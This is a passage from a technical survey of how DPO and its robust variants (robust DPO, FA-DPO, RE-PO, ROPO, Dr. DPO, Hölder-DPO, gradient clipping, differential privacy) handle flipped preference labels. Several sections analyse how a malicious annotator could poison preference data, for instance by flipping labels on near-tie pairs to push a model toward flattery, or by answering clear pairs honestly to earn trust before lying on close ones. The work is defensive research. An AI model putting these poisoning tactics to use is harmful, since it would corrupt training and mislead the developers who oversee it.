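Under DPO, a label has almost no effect once the model strongly agrees with it. Under robust DPO, the slope never falls below e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.125 for an error rate of 10% and 0.75 for 30%. This constant is needed to make the average slope over noisy labels match the DPO slope for correct labels. When the model confidently ranks a pair correctly, an occasional flipped label on a similar pair pushes hard against that ranking, and the many correct labels must each push slightly the other way to cancel it.

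This balance requires several labels to affect the same parameter. If four of the five politeness labels agree, the vote share is 80%. At an error rate of 30%, even unanimous annotators would produce a share of only 70% on average. The corrected estimate would therefore be 125%, which is impossible, so robust DPO drives the parameter to infinity, whereas ordinary DPO fits 80%. With few labels per direction, as under active selection with a small budget, chance alone will often produce such splits. A malicious annotator can also produce one by flipping a minority label when the vote is three to two.

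A large neural network behaves almost as if it had a separate parameter for each comparison, and a dataset usually contains only one label for each. The robust loss for a single comparison falls without limit as the margin grows. In practice the developer stops training after a fixed number of steps, and until then every label, including the false ones, keeps pushing the margin in its own direction. With label smoothing, by contrast, the slope of the loss reaches zero at a margin of log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 for an error rate e of 10%, and beyond that point the loss pushes the margin back down.

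### Experiments with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss on film reviews. A GPT-2 model wrote four continuations for the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When they used the same corrections to train a separate reward model for RLHF, label smoothing did better than no correction (0.87 against 0.78), and the robust loss was again best at 0.94.

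This is close to an ideal test for the unbiased loss. The flips were independent of content and all 10,000 labels concerned sentiment, so correct labels, which all pointed in the same direction, outnumbered false ones three to two. The filter had also removed the closest pairs.

They ran a second test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without adding label flips. Robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting point by 51%, against 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing. They tried four values of e for robust DPO on part of the test set and found that 0.1 worked best, then used that value for label smoothing without tuning it separately.

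Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent comparison in *CompassDPO*, since they developed neither correction. They trained Pythia-2.8B for one epoch on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model's answer was safer than the preferred answer in the dataset, and a separate classifier, MD-Judge, counted unsafe responses.

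| Labels flipped | DPO: win rate / unsafe | Label smoothing: win rate / unsafe | Robust DPO: win rate / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% / 57.1% | 45.3% / 60.3% | 46.5% / 57.8% |
| 10% | 45.1% / 60.8% | 44.4% / 66.2% | 46.3% / 59.0% |
| 20% | 43.2% / 66.3% | 43.9% / 67.0% | 44.1% / 60.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% / 69.1% | 42.7% / 71.3% | 43.0% / 65.7% |

Robust DPO kept a slightly higher win rate than DPO and label smoothing, but its win rate fell by more than three points as flips rose from 0% to 30%, while theirs each fell by about two and a half. Its share of unsafe responses rose by about 8 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two. Before any preference training, the model had a win rate of 40.2% and gave unsafe responses 73.3% of the time, so with 30% flips, training with any of the three losses improved it little. Liu and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original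 papers but did not state an assumed error rate, and robust DPO might have done better with the correct one. Their own method, which caps the largest losses in each batch, had a win rate of 55.1% with 30% flips. Most of that advantage cannot come from handling the added flips, because its win rate was already 59.9% without them.

The differences between the two corrections were much greater on stronger models with no added label flips. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate was 59.5% with label smoothing, 69.2% with DPO and 82.1% with robust DPO, and the share of unsafe responses was 37.9%, 26.6% and 6.6%. Genuine label errors in the dataset could explain part of this, but the ranking also matches the factors by which the losses rescale the labels. In a single epoch at a low learning rate, DPO may stop well short of its minimum, and a loss that keeps pushing on pairs the model already fits would get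 further. If so, robust DPO's results on real data come partly from harder training and are weak evidence that it tolerates wrong labels.

### Error rates that depend on the pair

A constant error rate is implausible, since annotators presumably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a separate rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the two responses' lengths, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) and the model's rewards for them, including the size of the gap between those rewards. None of these features depends on which response the annotator preferred. After a warm-up phase, training alternates between the language model and the regression.

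FA-DPO then uses the exact likelihood of a noisy label as its loss, −log[(1 − e)σ(m) + eσ(−m)], with the estimated e for that pair. Its slope is the DPO slope multiplied by

(1 − 2e)σ(m) / [ (1 − 2e)σ(m) + e ]

At a tie, the multiplier is 1 − 2e, and the slope is the same as under label smoothing. When the model strongly disagrees with a label, the multiplier approaches zero. With e = 0.3 and a margin of −3, the slope is 0.06, compared with 0.95 for DPO. An estimated rate of one half removes the pair from training, and a higher rate reverses the label.

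Near a tie, however, FA-DPO offers no more protection than robust DPO. The curvature there is (1 − 2e)² times that of DPO, a larger reduction than in the slope, so a flip moves the fitted model 1/(1 − 2e) times as far as under DPO. With e = 0.3, both FA-DPO and robust DPO fit 75% to the five politeness labels that split three to two. They must agree because Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO recovers the clean preferences when the error rates are right, and recovery requires the same stretching of vote shares.

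In their experiments, Xu and colleagues flipped preference labels based on the content of each pair. A randomly initialized logistic model assigned each pair a flip probability. They adjusted the model so that the number of pairs with a probability of at least 0.8 matched the number of flips they wanted, then flipped those pairs. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with AI-generated ratings.

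| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40%, robust DPO did worse than guessing and worse than making no correction. It assumes a constant flip rate, but here some types of pair had nearly all their labels reversed and others had none. On the reversed types, it pushes the model further toward the majority label, which is wrong. FA-DPO's performance hardly dropped. Although Xu and colleagues restricted its regression to length features in these runs, the predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. These flips were easy to learn because length predicts them so well. A malicious annotator whose flips depended on the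 meaning of the responses would leave no such pattern, and the regression has no feature for who gave the label.

Close pairs cause a more basic difficulty, because the votes alone cannot distinguish real disagreement from labelling errors. If three in five labels favour one response, annotators may truly be split 60–40 and make no errors, or they may be split 75–25 with an error rate of 30%. If the true split is even, the labels divide evenly whatever the error rate, so they contain no information about it. FA-DPO can separate preference from error only by assuming how each varies across pairs. The proof that its error rates converge also assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences.

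Because the size of the reward gap is one of its features, the regression can assign a high error rate to close pairs on which annotators honestly disagree. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that an error rate of one half filters out ambiguous pairs. If an active learner deliberately requests labels for near ties, the filter would discard those labels. The experiments with added flips do not test this, because Xu and colleagues first dropped every UltraFeedback pair with a score gap of 0.5 or less, about 31% of the training data.

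### Error rates that depend on the annotator

Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO), from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, infers how reliable each annotator is. It adapts a method that Dawid and Skene developed in 1979 for combining the judgements of unreliable observers. Let η be the current estimate of the probability that an annotator's label is correct. RE-PO combines η with the model's prediction to calculate the probability w that a particular label is correct:

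w = σ(m) · η / [ σ(m) · η + σ(−m) · (1 − η) ]

It then applies label smoothing with an error rate of 1 − w to that label, and moves the annotator's η towards the average w of her labels. For an annotator with η = 0.9, w is 0.99 if the model's margin for the answer she chose is 3, and 0.31 if the margin is −3.

When RE-PO is applied to DPO, a label keeps pushing the model towards the recorded winner as long as η is above one half, because w is then larger than σ(m), the model's own probability for that winner, and the slope, w − σ(m), stays positive. If σ(m) is very low, the push is weak but does not change direction. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that the loss turns towards the opposite answer as w approaches zero. The slope is identical to that of FA-DPO with e = 1 − η, because both methods maximize the same likelihood, but the error rate depends on the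 annotator in RE-PO and on the content of the pair in FA-DPO. RE-PO learns the reverse of what an annotator says only when η falls below one half. If a malicious annotator reversed all her answers on clear pairs, this would turn her labels into useful evidence.

In a test without added flips, RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 28.5% to 35.5%. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and robust DPO 28.1%. The size of the gain depends on the starting value of η, which was 0.9 in this run. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. The dataset had no annotator identities, so RE-PO estimated a single reliability for all the labels. On MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified annotators, RE-PO improved Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1%. In another experiment, with added noise and one or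 two simulated annotators, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated and not all equal to one half. Both conditions matter for active selection. An active learner's model is poorly calibrated in the early rounds, when each label has the most influence. When the model predicts one half, w equals η whichever answer the annotator gave, so her label leaves her reliability estimate unchanged and the loss is ordinary label smoothing with a constant error rate. A learner that queries only near ties would therefore learn almost nothing about which annotators are honest. If it queries a mixture of pairs, a malicious annotator can earn a high reliability estimate by answering the clear ones truthfully, then give false answers on the close ones.

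## Losses that discount surprising labels, and why close pairs escape them

FA-DPO and RE-PO both reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Several other losses do only this, without estimating an error rate for each pair or annotator. They treat improbability as evidence of error. If a model trained on thousands of labels gives the recorded winner a 2% chance of winning, the label is probably wrong. This works for a label that contradicts many others, but when the model rates a pair as a tie, neither label is improbable.

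### Bounded and redescending slopes

A loss has a bounded slope if there is a limit to how strongly one label can push the margin, however strongly the margin contradicts that label. The DPO slope, σ(−m), never exceeds 1. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a variant that uses squared error to pull the margin towards a fixed target. Its slope is unbounded because it grows in proportion to the distance between the margin and the target.

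A redescending slope meets the stricter condition of returning to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity. Fujisawa and colleagues took this condition from robust statistics and checked the common DPO variants against it. Label smoothing and robust DPO fail because their slopes approach 1 − e and (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), respectively.

FA-DPO and RE-PO share the mixture likelihood loss −log[(1 − e)σ(m) + eσ(−m)], where m is the model's margin in favor of the recorded winner and e is the label error rate. This loss discounts surprising labels because its slope falls toward zero as the model disagrees more strongly with a label. The loss is steepest at a margin of ½ log(e/(1 − e)). For an error rate of 20%, that margin is −0.69, where the model gives the recorded winner a one-in-three chance.

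Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, designed a slope that falls again at large disagreements but does not reach zero. They add a second term, σ(−m), to the DPO loss and give it α times the weight. The slope of the combined loss is

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−m) · [1 + α · σ(m)]

The factor in front scales the maximum weight to 1. At very negative margins, the weight approaches the factor itself, which is about 0.25 for α = 14, the value used in ROPO's main experiments. ROPO therefore reduces the weight of a surprising label by at most three quarters from the peak.

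Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, works on the whole dataset at once. Its loss is

−β′ · log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

where β′ is a positive constant separate from DPO's β. Differentiating with respect to the margin of one comparison gives the DPO slope multiplied by a weight:

w · σ(−m), where w = σ(m)^(1/β′) / average of σ(m)^(1/β′)

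Labels with a below-average probability lose weight, and a smaller β′ makes the discount steeper. Wu and colleagues' formula uses the hypothetical dataset that maximizes the likelihood of the labels, so it favours comparisons that the model already fits. They present the method as optimization against the worst case, which is the usual meaning of "distributionally robust", but a true worst case would give the most weight to surprising labels.

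Hölder-DPO, the method of Fujisawa and colleagues, replaces the divergence that DPO implicitly minimizes with one that is less sensitive to outliers. In their analysis, a flipped label's influence is proportional to its DPO gradient times σ(m)^g, where the exponent g is a setting. The resulting weight term is σ(m)^g · σ(−m). The loss they actually train is slightly different, because they approximate an integral by an average over the dataset:

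−(1 + g) · σ(m)^g + g · σ(m)^(1+g)

Its slope is g(1 + g) · σ(m)^g · σ(−m)², which also redescends. The table compares the slopes at a tie and at a margin of −4, where the model assigns the recorded winner a 1.8% probability.

| Loss | Slope at a tie | Slope at a margin of −4 | Margin where the slope peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.98 | none, keeps rising |
| Label smoothing, e = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.78 | none, keeps rising |
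| Robust DPO, e = 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.32 | none, keeps rising |
| Mixture likelihood, e = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before dividing by the average | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO weight term, g = 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO as trained, g = 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.69 |
| Hölder-DPO as trained, g = 2 | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0 |

At a margin of −4, the mixture likelihood reduces a label's influence to about a twentieth of what it is under DPO. At a tie, a label's influence is at or near its maximum under every loss in the lower half of the table.

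### The disagreement over Dr. DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO as bounded but not redescending, with the same limit as ordinary DPO. Yet the weight w above goes to zero as a label becomes less probable, and so does the slope. The two results differ because they use different averages in the denominator of w.

In Fujisawa and colleagues' theorem for Dr. DPO, the denominator of each flipped label's weight is an average over the flipped comparisons only. The mean weight of the flipped labels is therefore 1, however improbable they are, and their total contribution to the gradient cannot vanish. But the gradient in the theorem's proof uses an average over the whole dataset, as the loss does. When flips are rare, unflipped labels dominate that average, so the denominator stays well above zero while the numerator shrinks.

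Suppose 99 comparisons have a margin of 3 and one flipped comparison has a margin of −4, with β′ = 1. Averaging over all 100 gives the flipped label a weight of 0.019 and a slope of 0.02. Averaging over the flipped label alone gives it a weight of 1 and a slope of 0.98. Wu and colleagues define the Dr. DPO loss with the first kind of average, so its slope is redescending.

Dr. DPO does not discount any labels when all the labels in the average are equally improbable, because the weights then cancel to 1. This matters if training computes the average over small batches. Dr. DPO is identical to DPO on a batch of one comparison or a batch of exact ties, and a learner that selects near ties would supply roughly the second kind.

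### What Hölder-DPO proves and detects

The main theorem of Fujisawa and colleagues shows that a flipped label's influence, as measured by the influence function, goes to zero as the model's disagreement with the label grows without limit. The theorem assumes that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly. It does not bound the effect of a flip at any particular margin.

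To also handle datasets with many flips, Fujisawa and colleagues need a second assumption. The model must be able to represent the true preferences exactly, and near that solution the average of σ(m)^g over the flipped labels must be close to zero. A correct model would therefore give nearly every flipped label a very low probability. This is reasonable for clear pairs but fails for close ones. With g = 2, σ(m)^g is 0.05², or 0.0025, for a false label on a pair that honest annotators decide 95 to 5, but 0.16 on a 60–40 pair and 0.25 on an exact tie.

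Under this assumption, the trained model can estimate how many labels are wrong. The estimated share of correct labels is

(average of σ(m)) · (sum of σ(m)^g) / (sum of σ(m)^(1+g))

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong one a probability of 0, the formula returns the share of correct labels. If every pair is a tie, each probability is 0.5 and the formula returns 1, the value for a perfectly clean dataset, no matter how many labels are flipped.

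The method flags the least probable labels, up to the estimated number of errors. Fujisawa and colleagues tested it on a version of Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review task after flipping up to 40% of the labels at random. The estimated error rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the default setting of g = 2 gave an estimate of 24%, and 93% of the flagged labels had been flipped, so the method found about 55% of the flips. Setting g to 6 raised the estimate to 41% and the share of flips found to about 86%, but only 83% of the flagged labels had been flipped. A developer would need to know the true error rate to choose between these settings.

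They too removed the closest pairs before flipping labels, so the test contained few of the hardest pairs to check. Detection was nearly perfect in a second test on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. These pairs are probably even easier to check, since a model can learn to recognize GPT-4's writing and flag any label that favours the other response.

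When Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's original dialogues, with no added flips, it estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the flagged labels improved the results of every loss they tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full dataset. Nobody knows how many of the flagged labels were mistakes. When the researchers read some of the flagged examples, they often found prompts that a model should refuse and two responses that both gave the harmful information. Annotators had ranked such pairs inconsistently. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of robustness treats minority opinions as noise, and they advise against using the method where minority views matter.

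As a training loss, Hölder-DPO performed well with randomly flipped labels on larger models. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model trained with Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 63%, compared with 61% for Dr. DPO, 58% for DPO and 57% for robust DPO. Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO, the two losses with redescending slopes, also took the top two places on a 12-billion-parameter model.

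### Ties at the start of training

In DPO, the margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. Training usually starts at the reference, so every margin is zero at the first step and all labels get the same slope, whether true or false. A discount develops only as training on the labels makes the margins differ. A false label becomes improbable under the model only if enough true labels have moved the margin in the opposite direction.

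A false label with high leverage has few correct labels to counteract it, so it tends to escape the discount even if the learner does not seek out close pairs. Suppose a learner has a single label on politeness, the label is false, and a quadratic penalty with a curvature of 1 holds the parameter near zero. Under DPO, the fitted margin for the false answer is 0.40, so the trained model gives that answer a 60% chance. Because the fit has moved towards the label, the label does not look surprising. Similarly, the Charlestown tract in Welsch's housing data had the greatest influence on its own prediction but an unremarkable residual.

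Liang and colleagues prove a related result about detecting errors by their loss. ROPO alternates between training and discarding the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss, so it needs wrong labels to have higher losses than right ones. Take one pair with a correct label and one with a flipped label, and let P₁ and P₂ be the true probabilities of the correct answers. The DPO loss is sure to rank the two labels properly only if the model's predictions are within

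(1 − 2e)/2 · (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

of their final values. With 30% random flips and pairs that honest annotators decide 95 to 5, the model may be off by 18 percentage points. At 60–40 the tolerance shrinks to 4 points, and at 50–50 it is zero.

They argue that their additional term, σ(−m), solves this problem because it tolerates an error of up to 50 percentage points whatever the true probabilities. But the term's final prediction for any pair is 0% or 100%, depending on which response the majority prefers, so being within 50 points of it just means being on the correct side of a tie. The model must therefore already favor the majority's choice, which on a close pair is what the annotator is being paid to determine.

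ROPO's loss separated flipped labels from the rest better than DPO's in an experiment with Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries. Flipped labels made up 60% of the comparisons with the highest ROPO losses and about 34% of those with the highest DPO losses. In a test with Mistral-7B on general instructions, ROPO's loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3% when 40% of the labels were flipped, and lowered it from 90.6% to 89.2% when none were. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component, but at 40% flips it added 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 from the loss.

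### From probabilities to majority votes

The slopes alone understate what happens at a tie, because they leave out the curvature that resists the push. For a question with its own parameter, the fitted prediction can be calculated exactly. If a share q of the labels favours one response, and z is the model's margin in favour of that response, training stops where the pushes balance:

q · s(z) = (1 − q) · s(−z)

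DPO and the trained Hölder-DPO loss with g = 1 have the same solution, the vote share itself, σ(z) = q. With p = σ(m), the Hölder-DPO loss is −2p + p², which equals the squared error (1 − p)² minus 1, and squared error is smallest when the prediction matches the vote share. As the question becomes clearer, the flipped label's slope shrinks, but so does the curvature, and the two effects cancel. On a question with its own parameter, the Hölder-DPO loss therefore gives no more protection than DPO at any margin.

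Under the other losses, the predicted chance of the majority response is farther from 50% than its vote share. The next table gives this predicted chance before and after flipping one majority label, for five labels split 3–2 and for 100 labels split 90–10.

| Loss | 3–2 split, one flip | 90–10 split, one flip |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% → 40% | 90% → 89% |
| Hölder-DPO, g = 1 | 60% → 40% | 90% → 89% |
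| Mixture likelihood, e = 0.2 | 67% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 69% → 31% | 98.8% → 98.5% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 88% → 12% | 99.2% → 99.1% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Hölder-DPO, g = 2 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

Hölder-DPO with g = 2, the default in the experiments, in effect fits each question by majority vote. Its loss is symmetric, which means the losses for the two possible labels add up to a constant. The total loss on a question is then (2q − 1) times the loss for the majority answer, plus a constant, so only the sign of 2q − 1 affects where the minimum lies. Random flips shrink 2q − 1 towards zero without changing its sign, which is why symmetric losses tolerate them well. ROPO's additional term is also symmetric, and it dominates the loss when α is 14.

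A majority vote is very stable when lopsided but very unstable when close. Both properties come from the same stretching, so a developer cannot tune α, β′ or g to get the stability without the instability. In practice, early stopping and penalties prevent predictions from reaching 0% or 100%, but a false label on a close question still moves the model further than it would under DPO. In the 3–2 example, it moves the parameter by 0.81 under DPO and by 4.1 under ROPO. An active learner that selects near ties collects labels on the questions where these losses are least stable.

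Another drawback of the steepest discounts is that the outcome can depend on where training starts. This happens at β′ = 0.5, which Wu and colleagues give as an example of a conservative setting. If 60% of the labels favour a response but the model initially gives it less than a 40% chance, Dr. DPO treats the majority labels as errors and drives the prediction to zero. If an active learner continues training from its previous model after each batch of labels, a few false answers in the first batch could push a prediction below this threshold, and a later honest majority would not bring it back. Restarting each round from the reference model, where the prediction is 50%, would avoid this.

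Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps rather than ties. A false label on such a pair usually contradicts a confident prediction, so a redescending loss would discount it heavily. But by their account, the rule works because honest labels make large corrections when confident predictions are wrong. The loss would discount those labels just as heavily, preventing much of the learning as well as the attack.

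### Whether flips on close pairs do harm

Label errors on close pairs hardly matter when there is only one flip, or when there are many in random directions. If two responses are almost equally good, a model that picks the worse one loses little. At an exact tie, an honest label is as random as a coin toss, and flipping it at random leaves it just as random.

Flipped labels on close pairs can bias the model when many of them favour the same quality. Suppose an active learner collects 500 labels on pairs that honest annotators consider ties, where one response in each pair is slightly more flattering to the user. Honest labels would split about evenly, with chance variation of about 11 labels either way. One malicious annotator labels 50 of the pairs and always picks the more flattering response. Honest labelling would have picked it about 25 times, so only about 25 of her labels are flips.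 The expected split becomes 275 to 225, and under DPO the weight on flattery rises from zero to 0.20, more than twice its typical chance variation.

The effect on any one of these pairs is small, since the flattering response now has a 55% chance of winning. But the model applies the same weight on flattery to every response it compares. If another pair differs ten times as much in flattery, the margin is 2.0 and the flattering response has an 88% chance of winning. The discounting losses make this worse because, when 55% of labels favor a response, they give it more than a 55% chance of winning. The weight becomes 0.34 under the mixture likelihood with e = 0.2 and 1.30 under ROPO. Under Hölder-DPO with g = 2, it grows for as long as training continues.

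The reply also does not account for pairs that look close only because the model has not learned to tell the responses apart. If the training data contain nothing about some dangerous kind of request, the model may score a refusal and a harmful answer equally when nearly every honest annotator would prefer the refusal. Uncertainty sampling selects this pair as readily as one on which annotators are evenly split. A false label on this pair is a serious error, but at a margin of zero none of these losses treats it differently from a true label.

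DPO-PRO, a 2025 variant of DPO, penalizes confident predictions on pairs where the preference signal is weak. A simple penalty of this kind adds c · |m| to the loss of each comparison. It depends only on the size of the margin, so it is the same for a label and its flip. The slope factor stays at 1, as under DPO. At m = 0 the penalty favours neither answer, but it resists movement away from the tie. For a question with its own parameter, the fitted prediction is the larger of 50% and the majority's vote share minus c.

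With c = 0.05, the 275–225 split leaves the weight on flattery at zero, so the annotator's 25 flips have no effect. An honest majority of 55% would have no effect either, and an attacker who could raise the share to 65% would still move the prediction to 60%. To apply the penalty only where preferences are weak, the developer also needs to measure how strong they are. A single yes-or-no label per pair is not enough for that, and collecting several labels per pair would use up some of the savings from active selection.

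## Hard limits: clipping gradients and trimming comparisons

Losses that discount improbable labels give no protection on a pair the model rates as a tie. Hard limits can apply regardless of how improbable a label is. Clipping caps the size of the gradient from a comparison, and trimming drops some comparisons from training. However, neither directly limits leverage, and a cap low enough to affect near ties also applies to correct labels.

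### Clipping a batch and clipping each comparison

Developers of language models routinely clip the gradient of a whole batch. The training software sums the gradients from all the comparisons and, if the total is longer than a threshold, scales it down to the threshold. Every comparison's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so their relative influence stays the same. Suppose a batch contains three correct labels at a margin of 3, each contributing a gradient of size 0.05, and one flipped label at a margin of −3, contributing 0.95 in the opposite direction. The total is 0.80 in the wrong direction, and clipping it to 0.40 halves the step without correcting its direction.

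If each batch contains the whole dataset, batch clipping doesn't change the fitted model, because the total gradient is zero where training ends. With small batches, it can change the result slightly, since it shrinks some batches' gradients more than others.

Per-example clipping caps each comparison's gradient before summing the gradients. With a cap of 0.10, the three correct labels in the example still contribute 0.15 in total and the flipped one contributes only 0.10, so the step goes in the right direction. At a tie, though, all four labels contribute 0.5 each before clipping, and the cap shrinks them equally.

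In the log-linear model, a comparison's gradient has length β‖v‖σ(−m). Capping this length at τ replaces the DPO slope with the smaller of σ(−m) and τ/(β‖v‖), which is close to what Huber's estimator does in regression. The next table shows the surprising effect of the cap on a close question, using five politeness labels that split three to two, with β = ‖v‖ = 1 and no penalty on the parameter.

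| Cap on the slope | Fit to the 3–2 split | Fit after flipping one majority label | Change in the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 17% | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 7% | 5.28 |

A tighter cap makes the flip more damaging. The cap reduces each label's gradient, but near a tie it also makes the gradients on both sides the same size whatever the margin, which removes the curvature that would limit the parameter's movement. The parameter therefore keeps moving toward the side with more labels until the margin is so large that the majority's gradients are well below the cap.

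### Why clipping does not make a loss robust to label noise

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studies per-example gradient clipping in ordinary classification. It shows that for a linear model, clipping amounts to training on a "Huberised" loss, which follows the original loss up to a threshold and then continues in a straight line. It also proves that for any positive threshold, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly when the labels are clean. After labels in that dataset are flipped at random at a constant rate, the best classifier under the Huberised loss does no better than guessing.

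The proof relies on Long and Servedio's 2010 result on convex losses. The slope of a convex loss can level off but cannot fall as the model's disagreement with a label grows. A flipped label that the model contradicts with near certainty therefore pushes the model at least as hard as any other label in the same direction. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that real data may be more benign than their worst case.

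Their remedy clips a different quantity. The logistic loss first converts the margin to a probability p = σ(m) and then takes −log p. The second step has a derivative of size 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Menon and colleagues cap this derivative at τ and leave the conversion to a probability alone. The slope with respect to the margin is then

σ(−m) if p is above 1/τ, and τ · p · (1 − p) if p is below it

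At very negative margins the second expression goes to zero, so the loss has a redescending slope. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) gives the same explanation of why clipping works at the probabilities but not at the model's raw scores.

In preference learning, this variant has the same weakness at a tie as other redescending losses. With τ = 10, it is identical to DPO whenever the model gives the recorded winner more than a 10% chance, so it changes nothing near a tie. With τ = 2, it starts to discount a label as soon as the margin turns negative. For the politeness labels that split three to two, it then predicts 75%, and flipping one label changes the prediction to 25%.

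Menon and colleagues also tested batch clipping on image classifiers after changing a fixed share of the training labels at random. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Dataset and loss | No label noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary loss | 92.4% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, batch clipping | 88.3% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clipped probability derivative | 91.6% | 83.6% | 72.2% |
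| CIFAR-100, ordinary loss | 66.6% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100, batch clipping | 28.8% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, clipped probability derivative | 66.2% | 44.4% | 18.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to batch clipping. Its threshold was fixed at 0.1, which lowered the CIFAR-100 score by 38 points even without noise, whereas τ for the paper's own loss was chosen on noisy validation data. A looser threshold would probably have done less harm, but the theory gives no reason to think it would have come close to the variant's results.

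*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) caps the size of the model's output scores instead, which also bounds the loss on any one label. It reports better results than gradient clipping and further gains from combining the two. The equivalent in DPO would be to cap the margin, which would not affect near ties.

### Short gradients in little-known directions

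The norm of a label's gradient doesn't indicate how far that label can move the fitted model. In the earlier example with 95 labels on length and 5 on politeness, every gradient has a norm of about 0.5, but flipping a length label moves the length parameter by 0.042, while flipping a politeness label moves the politeness parameter by 0.8. No cap on the gradient norm can therefore distinguish the two kinds of label.

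A label with a shorter gradient can even have more influence. Suppose the two responses in each politeness pair differ only slightly in politeness, so that v has length 0.1. The gradients from these pairs can't exceed 0.1, so clipping at 0.1 would leave them unchanged while shrinking most of the gradients from the length pairs. If the five politeness labels split three to two, the fitted parameter is 4.05, because a small difference needs a large parameter to produce a 60% preference. Flipping one majority label changes the parameter to −4.05. This moves the prediction for the pairs in the dataset only from 60% to 40%, but it moves the prediction for a new pair with a politeness difference of 1 from 98% to 2%.

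### Adding noise to clipped gradients

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that accounts for leverage. Researchers developed it to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data. A randomized training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one item and any set of possible models, the probability that training produces a model in that set differs by a factor of at most e^ε. The usual training method, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, clips each example's gradient at τ, sums the gradients and adds random noise proportional to τ. One label can change the sum by at most 2τ, and the noise is large enough to hide that change.

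*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) points out that differential privacy also limits an attacker. Its proof changes the dataset one item at a time. Each step changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so altering k labels changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing a model that ranks harmful answers above safe ones when annotators label honestly. With ε = 0.1, a single flipped label can raise this chance to at most 1.1%, and 25 flips can raise it to at most 12%. An attacker needs at least 40 flips to reach 50%. With ε = 1, four flips may be enough, and for five or more the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. If a malicious annotator answers 50 questions and flips every label, ε must be below 0.08 to keep the bound under 50%. The training method of Abadi and colleagues also allows a small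 probability that the guarantee fails, which grows with the number of flips.

A small ε requires a lot of noise. One simple private method fits the model and then adds noise to the result. The scale of the noise is the largest possible influence of one label, divided by ε. With five politeness labels and a penalty that adds 1 to the curvature, a flip near a tie moves the parameter by 0.44, so at ε = 0.1 the noise would have a scale of at least 4.4. Five unanimous honest labels move the parameter by only 1.18, so the noise would obscure their effect.

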